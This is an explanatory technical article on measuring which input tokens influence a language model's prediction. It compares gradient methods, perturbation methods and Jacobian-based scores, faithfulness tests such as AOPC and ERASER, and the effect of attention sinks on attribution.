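# Gradient and Perturbation Measures of Which Inputs Influence a Language Model's Output

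## What it means for an input to influence a prediction

Input attribution assigns each part of a model's input a number, called an attribution score, to measure how much that part influenced the output. With a language model, the parts are usually words or fragments of words, and the output is usually the model's prediction of the next one. Developers use the scores to work out why a model produced a wrong word, or to check whether it relied on something it should have ignored, such as a person's gender. The two main approaches are gradient methods, which differentiate the output with respect to the input, and perturbation methods, which change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They can rank the same words differently, partly because people use "influence" for several quantities.

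### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, uses the example prompt "The capital of France is". A typical tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, splits this prompt into five, one per word. The model then looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called the token embedding, which turns the prompt into a list of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_5$. Each vector has $d$ entries, where $d$ is often a few thousand.

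The layers of the network mix information between these vectors. What matters for the next token is the vector that comes out at the last position, the final hidden state $y$. In the notation of Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, the whole computation is

$$y = f(x_1, \dots, x_T), \qquad z = Wy, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the row for "Paris" by $y$ gives the logit of "Paris", which is the model's raw score for that token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

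Anyone explaining the prediction has to choose between explaining the logit and explaining the probability. The choice matters because the probability of "Paris" can rise when the logit of "Lyon" falls, even if the logit of "Paris" doesn't change. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) searches for images that maximise an image classifier's raw score for a class, rather than its probability, because the search could raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes.

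### Gradients and the Jacobian

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as one input number changes. The gradient collects the derivatives of a single output number with respect to many input numbers. "France" is the fourth token of the prompt, so the gradient of the "Paris" logit at "France" is $g_4 = \partial z_{\text{Paris}} / \partial x_4$, a vector with $d$ entries. Its use is to predict the effect of a small change $\delta$ to the embedding:

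$$z_{\text{Paris}}(x_4 + \delta) \approx z_{\text{Paris}}(x_4) + g_4 \cdot \delta.$$

Each of the $d$ entries of the hidden state $y$ has a gradient with respect to $x_t$. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian at token $t$, the $d \times d$ matrix $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$, which fully describes how the hidden state responds to a tiny change in $x_t$. The gradient of the "Paris" logit is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, $g_t^\top = w_{\text{Paris}}^\top J_t$, where the weights $w_{\text{Paris}}$ are the "Paris" row of $W$.

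Most scores use this one direction rather than the full matrix because it takes less computation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients for training, gives the gradient of one output number at every input position in a single backward pass. The full Jacobian takes $d$ such passes, as Liu and colleagues point out, which means thousands for one prediction.

### Four quantities with one name

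A gradient measures sensitivity, such as how far the logit of "Paris" moves when the embedding of "France" changes by a very small amount. Liu and colleagues define influence as the length of the vector $v^\top J_t$ for some direction of interest $v$. Multiplied by the size of a small change, this length gives the largest movement along $v$ that any change of that size could cause. The changed embedding will normally not belong to any word. A large sensitivity also doesn't show whether "France", as it stands, supports "Paris". Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, explain with pictures of cars that the derivative shows what change would make the image more or less like a car, but not what in the image indicates a car.

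The removal effect is the change in the output when "France" is deleted, leaving the prompt "The capital of is". Bau Lab describes the simplest method, which records the probability $p$ of the original prediction, removes token $i$, runs the model again to get $p_i$, and gives the token a score of $p - p_i$. This score is called the leave-one-out effect, and it requires one extra run per token. Some of the change may come from the sentence being broken rather than from the loss of that particular word.

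The replacement effect compares the prompt with a version in which a specific alternative replaces part of the input, a change called a counterfactual perturbation. If "Italy" replaces "France", a competent model should switch from "Paris" to "Rome". The measured effect depends on the alternative chosen. Replacing "France" with "Italy" tests whether the model uses the country's identity while preserving any information it gets from the presence of a country name in that position, whereas deleting the word disrupts both.

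A token's share of a prediction is measured relative to a baseline, a reference input such as five blank padding tokens. If the logit of "Paris" is 3 on the baseline and 15 on the real prompt, there are 12 units to divide among the prompt's five tokens. Scores that add up to exactly 12 satisfy completeness. A different baseline can change the scores a great deal, so a share has to be reported with its baseline.

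In a linear model, these four quantities are closely related. In a simple example, each embedding is a single number, and the "Paris" logit is $2x_4$ plus terms for the other tokens. "France" is 3, "Italy" is −1, the baseline value is 0.5, and removal sets the number to 0.

| Quantity | Definition for token $t$ | "France" in the toy model | Methods that measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | size of $\partial z / \partial x_t$ | 2 | gradient |
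| Removal effect | $z$ with the token minus $z$ without it | 6 | perturbation |
| Replacement effect | $z$ with the token minus $z$ with the alternative | 8 | perturbation |
| Share | $a_t$, where all the $a_t$ sum to $z(\text{input}) - z(\text{baseline})$ | 5 | either family |

Both gradient and perturbation methods can divide the total into shares. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a token's effect over all combinations of other tokens that could be present.

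In the toy model, you can calculate the other three numbers from the weight, 2, by multiplication. This doesn't work for a real network, because the gradient changes with the input. You can still estimate the effect of replacing "France" with "Italy" by multiplying the gradient at "France" by the difference between the two words' embeddings, but you need experiments to find out how accurate the estimate is.

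An intervention sets an input, or a value inside the network, by hand and reruns the model to see what changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes or blanks out that input or value. Bau Lab warns students that attribution is not causation and tells them to check a high score on "France" by changing the word to "Italy". Liu and colleagues call their gradient scores causal. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A trained network is a fixed function, so its gradient is a causal fact about it, the change in output per unit of change in input as the intervention gets smaller and smaller. But the gradient alone can't determine the effect of an intervention as large as changing a whole word.

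Attention weights set how much each position draws on the others within a layer, but they do not in general show what a prediction depends on. According to *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), this is likely because the weights apply to vectors that already mix information from many tokens. In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018), the weights revealed little about why a model judged two sentences contradictory, while the derivative of the decision with respect to the similarity scores behind the weights highlighted the conflict between "is playing" and "taking a nap".

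### Where the two families come from

Researchers measured influence by removing inputs before they used gradients. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) describes work on expert systems from 1988 and 1992 that left out pieces of evidence and measured how much the system's conclusion changed. The paper itself proposed explaining a single decision by the gradient of the class probability at that data point, and tried this on iris flowers, handwritten digits and chemicals that may cause mutations. Simonyan and colleagues (2013) applied the gradient to deep image networks, ranking a photograph's pixels by the size of the derivative of the class score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used perturbation instead, covering parts of an image and measuring how the classifier's output changed. In an early application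 of gradients to text, *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) computed derivatives with respect to word embeddings in sentiment classifiers. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) turned to removal, arguing that the derivative treats the decision score as a linear combination of the input features.

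One example from the 2015 paper shows why Li and his co-authors might have wanted to switch from measuring sensitivity to removing inputs. A simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. Yet the gradient scores put all the emphasis on the second clause and none on "I hate the movie". When the network was given the second clause alone, it confidently labelled it positive. Removing the first clause therefore changed the prediction from negative to positive, even though the network's sensitivity to that clause was close to zero. The example clearly shows that sensitivity and removal can disagree, but it involves only one sentence and one small network, and Li and his co-authors offered it as an illustration of a limitation.

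The erasure study scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was erased. Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. "Bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" had one of the most negative scores. Scoring against the correct label is useful for finding errors, but when the model is wrong, how much a word helps it predict the correct label differs from how much the word influenced its actual output.

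### Faithfulness

An attribution score is a claim about a model, and the claim can be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. Attribution scores are therefore faithful to the extent that they match what the output depends on. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose a small model predicts "Paris" after every sentence that starts with "The capital of", whatever country comes next. A highlight on "capital" and "France" would convince almost anyone, but the highlight on "France" would be unfaithful because the prediction doesn't depend on the country. Readers could not discover this by looking at the highlight alone.

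Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet none of the highlights would have anything to do with how the model reached its output. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out both human ratings and users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, since an explanation should work just as well for a mistaken prediction.

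They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so with enough effort someone will find an input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, and decide when it is faithful enough to use. They leave open exactly how to do that.

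### Removal tests

The common way to put a number on faithfulness is a removal test: take out the tokens with the highest scores and see how far the prediction falls. Samek and colleagues introduced the best-known version for images, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Rank the regions of the input from most to least relevant, destroy them one after another in that order, and average the drop:

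$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals, $f$ is the model's score for the class, and the angle brackets average over all test examples. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) uses a version for text that takes the probability of the predicted class as the score and removes up to ten words. The sum in this version starts at 1 instead of 0, which doesn't change the total because the term for zero removals is zero.

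Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 on the full prompt, 0.10 without "France", 0.50 without "capital" and 0.05 without either. A method's score is the average drop in probability after removing zero, one and two words in its ranked order. Ranking "France" first and "capital" second scores $(0 + 0.70 + 0.75)/3 \approx 0.48$. The reverse order scores $(0 + 0.30 + 0.75)/3 = 0.35$. Higher is better, so the test favours ranking the more influential word first.

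ERASER, the benchmark from DeYoung and colleagues, consists of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. It comes with two measures for a set of selected tokens $r$, the rationale. With $m(x)_j$ for the model's probability of its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

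Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction's probability when the rationale is removed, so a faithful rationale should score high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. For the rationale "capital", "France", the invented numbers give a comprehensiveness of $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$. If the two words alone still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.60, sufficiency would be $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$. For continuous scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn as the rationale and average the results, as in AOPC.

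Their results support the distinction between plausible and faithful. On movie reviews, attention weights agreed best with the passages that people had marked, scoring 0.417, compared with 0.385 for gradients, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME is a perturbation method that runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. On comprehensiveness the order was reversed, with 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, compared with 0.058 for random scores. LIME's lead is perhaps unsurprising, since the comprehensiveness test also perturbs the input. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, gradient scores did better than random ones on comprehensiveness (0.059 to 0.034) but worse on sufficiency (0.136 to 0.122), where lower is better.

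All these tests measure the effect of removing tokens, usually several at once. A gradient method that does badly on them has failed to predict removal effects, which is a serious fault only if you wanted removal effects rather than sensitivities. Samek and colleagues found that on one of their three image collections, ranking regions by the gradient did worse than ranking them at random. They attributed this partly to the images being unlike those the network was trained on, and partly to the gradient measuring something slightly different from removal effects.

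*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) reports a similar gap on text. The study deleted words from documents that a classifier had got wrong, starting with the words that scored lowest for the true class. Accuracy rose when the scores came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the total evidence for a class among the words and allows negative amounts, because the lowest-scoring words were evidence against the true class. Deleting the words with the lowest gradient scores affected accuracy less than deleting words at random. A small gradient means that small changes to a word hardly affect the classifier, which is a poor indicator of whether the word is evidence for or against the class.

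## Scores computed from the Jacobian

In a model whose vectors have 2,000 entries, each token's Jacobian $J_t$ has four million entries, too many to serve as a score. Gradient methods reduce it to one number per token in two steps. They first choose a direction $v$ in the output, such as the direction that raises the logit of "Paris", and compute the vector $v^\top J_t$. They then turn this vector into a number, usually by taking its length or its dot product with the token's embedding. The choice of direction and the choice of how to get a number from the vector can each change which token scores highest.

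### Why one backward pass is enough

A network is a chain of layers, so by the chain rule its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, $A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$, where $A_1$ belongs to the first layer and $A_L$ to the last. Backpropagation starts with the row vector $v^\top$ on the left and multiplies it by $A_L$, then by $A_{L-1}$, and so on down to the embeddings. Each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, which takes much less computation than multiplying two matrices. Each layer takes in the vectors of all positions together, so a single pass gives the vector-Jacobian product $v^\top J_t$ for every token in the prompt.

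Each backward pass returns one combination of the rows of $J_t$, weighted by $v$, so computing the full matrix takes many passes. Setting $v = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$ gives the first row, $v = (0, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$ the second, and so on. Liu and colleagues avoid this by defining the single number $v^\top y$ and using standard software to differentiate it like a training loss. On one RTX A4000 graphics card, the backward pass for one of their examples took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

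### The length of the gradient

Suppose you change the embedding of token $t$ by a small vector $\delta$ whose length is at most $\varepsilon$. The hidden state moves by about $J_t \delta$, and its movement along $v$ is about $v^\top J_t \delta$. This is the dot product of the two vectors $g = J_t^\top v$ and $\delta$, which equals $\|g\| \|\delta\| \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$ and uses the full length $\varepsilon$:

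$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} v^\top J_t \delta = \varepsilon \, \|v^\top J_t\|.$$

Dividing by $\varepsilon$ leaves $\|v^\top J_t\|$, which Liu and colleagues use as their influence score. When $v$ is the "Paris" row of $W$, this score is the length of the gradient of the "Paris" logit, known as the gradient norm.

Take a prompt of two tokens in a model with two-dimensional vectors, where

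$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, the products are the first rows, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the first token scores 2 and the second scores 1. With $v = (0, 1)$, the products are the second rows, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, so the scores are 1 and 3. Which token matters more therefore depends on the output that $v$ selects.

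You could measure the size of the whole Jacobian instead of choosing a direction. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ for the first token and $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ for the second. But computing this norm requires every row, and it weights all directions equally, including those that hardly affect any word's probability. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), a study of how influence depends on a token's position, instead plots the length of the gradient of a single number computed from the logits, and notes that this isn't the same as the Jacobian's Frobenius norm.

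The score also depends on how the gradient's length is measured. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum determines the largest possible shift when every entry of the embedding can move by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The two measures can rank gradients differently. The gradient $(3, 0)$ has an ordinary length and an L1 norm of 3, while $(2, 2)$ has a smaller length, about 2.83, but a larger L1 norm, 4.

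### Gradient × input

Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding, $g_t \cdot x_t$. Unlike a gradient norm, it can be negative, so it can show whether a token raises or lowers the model's score for a word. In a linear model it equals the amount the output would fall if you set the embedding to zero, and in a real network it estimates that fall from the slope at the actual input.

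Suppose both tokens in the example have the embedding $(0, 1)$. With $v = (1, 0)$ the gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so gradient × input gives 0 for the first token and 1 for the second. This reverses the ranking by gradient norm. The output is most sensitive to the first entry of the first token's embedding, but that entry is zero, so the token contributes nothing through it.

The gradient × input score depends on where zero lies in the embedding space, which has no particular meaning for language. If you shifted every embedding by the same vector and had the first layer subtract it, the model's outputs and the gradient norms would stay the same, but the gradient × input scores would change.

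Papers also use the name for different quantities. Yin and Neubig use the dot product of the embedding and the gradient. Liu and colleagues multiply the two entry by entry and take the length of the resulting vector, which discards the sign and prevents entries from cancelling. With an embedding of $(1, 1)$ and a gradient of $(2, -2)$, the dot product is 0 and the length is about 2.83, so results for one version don't automatically apply to the other.

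### Choosing the output to explain

The simplest choice is one logit, where $v$ is the row $w_i$ for the word of interest. The log-probability also takes the competing words into account. Since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, differentiating it amounts to choosing

$$v = w_i - \sum_j p_j w_j,$$

which is the row for word $i$ minus the average row, weighted by the model's current probabilities. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a method that adds second derivatives to the gradient because first derivatives can miss an influence altogether, explains the log-probability of the target word. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, use the gradient norm of the probability itself. Its gradient is $p_i$ times the gradient of the log-probability, and since $p_i$ is the same for every input token, the two choices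 rank the tokens identically.

A third possibility is to differentiate the difference between two outputs, which helps explain why the model preferred one word to another. Yin and Neubig argue that a single logit combines everything the model needs to pick a word, including its part of speech, number, tense and meaning. In their example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last token, here "from", which rules out verbs that don't end in "-ing" but doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other verbs that do. Contrasting "barking" with "crying", which for logits means setting $v = w_{\text{barking}} - w_{\text{crying}}$, highlights "dog" instead. Contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop". Logits and log-probabilities give the same scores for such a contrast,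 because the term $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ cancels.

In the two-token example, let $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ be the rows for two candidate words. The contrast is $v = (1, -1)$, the products are $(2, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, and the scores are $\sqrt{5}$ and $\sqrt{10}$. The second token therefore influences the choice between the two words more, even though the first token has more effect on the first word's logit.

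Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on 12 types of sentence pair that differ in grammar, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". They used a rule to mark the words that determine the correct form, here "teenagers". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores agreed with the marked words better than the ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage was usually greater when the marked word was further from the prediction. They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 percent with gradient × input, and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version.

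Neither experiment is evidence of faithfulness by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. The first assumes that the model relies on the words a grammarian would point to, and the second measures how useful the explanations are to people. The experiments do support the claim that contrastive explanations address a more specific question. In a further analysis consistent with this claim, Yin and Neubig contrasted frequent target words with 10,000 alternatives and grouped the alternatives that had similar explanations. When the target was a male pronoun, the female pronouns often fell into one group, which suggests that GPT-2 uses similar evidence to rule out similar words.

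You can explain a generated passage by adding up the log-probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it, and differentiating the sum. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution scores, does this for the answer options of multiple-choice questions. It gives each word of the question a gradient × input score for each option. Because differentiation is linear, a question word's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for each answer word. A question word that raises the log-probability of one answer word and lowers that of another by the same amount will therefore score zero. Since the answer is treated as fixed, the scores can show what made it more or less probable, but not what the model would have written instead.

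### The three Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues call their three methods Jacobian Scopes. All use the length $\|v^\top J_t\|$ and differ only in the direction $v$. The Semantic Scope uses the row of $W$ for a target word, so its score is the gradient norm of that word's logit. In one example with LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open model, the score links the prediction that a person is "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and "conservative" to "the South". In another, based on instructions to a chatbot, the logit of "truthful" depends most on "deceive", and that of "nice" on "argue". The paper presents the first example as a sign of possible political bias. But the score measures only sensitivity, so it doesn't show that the name of another university would change the prediction.

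The Fisher Scope scores each input token's influence on the whole distribution over next words. The usual measure of how far a distribution has moved from $p$ to $p'$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i / p'_i)$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. At the actual input the two are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero in every direction. A gradient method that differentiated it there would give every token a score of zero.

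The tokens differ in how steeply the divergence curves upward as you move away from the minimum. For a small change $\delta$ to token $t$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) W.$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the distribution with respect to the hidden state. The product $J_t \delta$ is the change in the hidden state, and multiplying it by $W$ gives the changes in the logits. The bracketed matrix is used to compute the variance of these changes, weighted by the probabilities, and the divergence is about half that variance. If every logit changes by the same amount, the variance is zero and the distribution does not change.

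The formula gives the exact second derivative at the actual input using only the ordinary Jacobian. Second derivatives of a deep network normally take a lot of computation because they include the curvature of the network itself. Here, the chain rule multiplies that curvature by the slope of the divergence with respect to the hidden state, which is zero at the actual input, so the curvature term vanishes.

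A complete score would average the divergence over small changes in all directions. This average is proportional to

$$\mathrm{tr}(J_t^\top F J_t) = \sum_i \lambda_i \|u_i^\top J_t\|^2,$$

where $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors of $F$, the independent directions in which the hidden state can move, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly movement along $u_i$ changes the distribution. Each term requires a backward pass. The Fisher Scope keeps only the first and largest direction, $v = u_1$. Over 1,000 passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, $\lambda_1$ made up about 37 percent of the sum of the $\lambda_i$ on average, and the first ten made up about 65 percent. So the shortcut leaves out a good deal of the information, although using up to 256 directions improved the results on a removal test only slightly.

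With only two possible next words, $F$ has a single direction that affects the prediction, $w_1 - w_2$. The Fisher Scope then ranks the tokens in the same order as the gradient norm of the contrast between the two words. With a larger vocabulary, it finds the weighted contrast between groups of words along which the prediction changes most easily.

Liu and colleagues applied the Fisher Scope to LLaMA-3.2 3B as it translated Dante's *Inferno*. When the model translated "mondo" as "world", the main influence was "mondo" itself. The line "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" ("I pray thee to bring me to another's mind") has no word-for-word English equivalent. For this line, the model spread its probability over several possible phrasings, and several Italian words influenced the output at once. A score for one target word would have explained only one arbitrarily chosen phrasing.

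The Temperature Scope scores inputs by their effect on the model's confidence in its prediction. It splits the hidden state into its length and its direction, $y = \|y\|\, \hat{y}$, so that the logits become $\|y\|\, W\hat{y}$. With the direction fixed, a longer hidden state gives a sharper distribution. In a two-word vocabulary with logits of 1 and 0, the first word has a probability of about 73 percent, and tripling the length raises this to about 95 percent. The derivative of the length is $\hat{y}^\top J_t$, so the method sets $v = \hat{y}$.

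The Temperature Scope is mainly used for series of numbers, where the predicted probabilities form a roughly bell-shaped curve over the possible next values. If the logits near the peak $\mu$ follow the parabola $\|y\|\,(c - b(n - \mu)^2)$ for a number $n$, the variance of the curve is $1 / (2 b \|y\|)$. The score measures a token's influence on this variance only if $b$ stays constant, and Liu and colleagues treat $b$ as a constant of the model. But changing a token usually changes the direction $\hat{y}$ as well as the length $\|y\|$, which changes $b$ too, so the score captures only part of the token's effect on the variance.

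When LLaMA-3.2 continued a series from the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model whose patterns recur without ever repeating exactly, the scores were high for earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. This supports the conjecture that language models forecast by finding the closest match in the history and copying what came next. With Brownian motion, in which every step is random, the scores were higher for recent values, but also for chance resemblances, such as a sudden drop around position 100 that resembled one at the end of the series, around position 360. Adding a steady drift to the Lorenz series, which put the early values outside the later range, weakened the influence of the early part. These results are consistent with pattern matching, but the scores measure only sensitivity.

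The other two Scopes did less well on the same kind of data. The Semantic Scope with "84" as the target highlighted the inputs that raised the logit of "84" but missed those that supported neighbouring values. The Fisher Scope gave low scores to early numbers, perhaps because it also counts changes among the many non-number words in the vocabulary.

### How the scores compare on a removal test

Liu and colleagues ran a version of the AOPC removal test on six models from three families, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks with their English translations. The test sets the embeddings of the highest-scored 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens to zero and averages the resulting falls in the log-probability of the correct last word.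 The table gives the average fall, so higher is better. A fall of 1.3 leaves a word with about 27 percent of its original probability.

| Model | Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | IWSLT | 0.30 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
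| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | IWSLT | 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3 1B | LAMBADA | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B | IWSLT | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | IWSLT | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
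| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | IWSLT | 0.20 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 4B | LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B | IWSLT | 0.18 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The best Scope beats random removal by between 0.61 and 1.52, but beats the better of the two older gradient methods by at most 0.16. Gradients clearly identify tokens whose removal matters, and the choice of gradient score makes little difference on most of these models. The main exception is integrated gradients, which falls well behind on several models. Input × gradient, used here in its unsigned version, does better than the Semantic Scope in six of the twelve settings and worse in the other six.

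In a passage-by-passage comparison, the best Scope was significantly ahead of the best older method in 10 of the 12 settings. The difference was not significant for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation, and integrated gradients was ahead by 0.145 for Gemma-3 4B on translation. The 0.145 doesn't fit the table, where the two methods tie at 1.20, because the average of the paired differences should equal the difference between the averages. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods were chosen using the same passages on which they were tested.

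Liu and colleagues were surprised that the Fisher and Temperature Scopes did so well, because neither uses the correct word, whose log-probability the test measures. They conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a more reliable guide to what matters causally than influence on one logit. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the target-specific methods in the table all differentiate the logit, which ignores the competing words, rather than the log-probability that the test measures. A fairer comparison would include the gradient of the log-probability, which needs no more computation.

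The results also depend on what replaces the removed embeddings. A second run used the embedding of a padding token instead of zeros. A Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 settings, including Gemma-3 4B translation, but on Gemma-3 1B the advantage over random removal nearly disappeared. On LAMBADA, random removal scored 0.63 and every gradient method scored 0.80 or 0.81. With zeros, the best Scope had led random removal by 1.25. For that model, much of the original gap depended on the effect of zeroing the embeddings.

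Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe only small changes around the actual input and don't show how the network's components produce the output. They also found that the first few tokens of a series got high scores that seemed unwarranted, and attributed these to attention sinks.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of the attention although it carries little information. Each layer of a model has attention heads, which are parallel units that move information between positions. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of these heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that models often use several initial tokens as sinks, and that keeping four of them was enough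 to restore performance on long texts.

Attention sinks seem to arise partly because softmax forces each head's attention weights to add up to one, even when no token has information useful to that head. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters when the weights came from a sigmoid function, which doesn't make them add up to one.

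Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show how these weights affect gradients. In an attention head, position $t$ receives a weighted sum of the vectors $m_s$ that the positions up to $t$ pass on, with attention weights $a_{ts}$. Backpropagation uses the same weights in reverse:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity being differentiated and $g_t$ is its gradient at the head's output for position $t$. Suppose 100 later positions each give the first token a weight of 0.6 and some other early token a weight of 0.01. If the $g_t$ are all equal to $g$, the first token collects a gradient of $60g$ and the other token a gradient of $g$.

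Chen and colleagues found that in the models they measured, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31. That factor doesn't apply directly to attribution scores, because they differentiated the training loss, which sums over the predictions at all positions, and measured the gradient inside the layers rather than at the embeddings. Between layers, these models rescale each position's vector to a standard size, which shrinks the gradient roughly in proportion to the vector's original size. The vector at the first token is often very large, so this step removes much of the excess gradient.

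Sinks also form at special tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) replaced one token in a text with the end-of-sequence marker and kept the rest the same. In models with ordinary attention, the marker became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 percent of cases. Gradients at the first position, which had been the main sink, were still amplified by a factor of 24 to 29. Gated attention, a modified attention layer, reduced the amplification at the sink by a factor of 2.5 to 3.8 without moving the sink.

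A high score at a sink may accurately measure sensitivity, since the output can respond strongly to small changes in the first token's embedding even if the word itself is irrelevant to the prediction. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful to the model because attending to the first token reduces mixing among the other tokens, which keeps the output from being too sensitive to each of them. If so, a sink can raise the first token's score while lowering the scores of the others.

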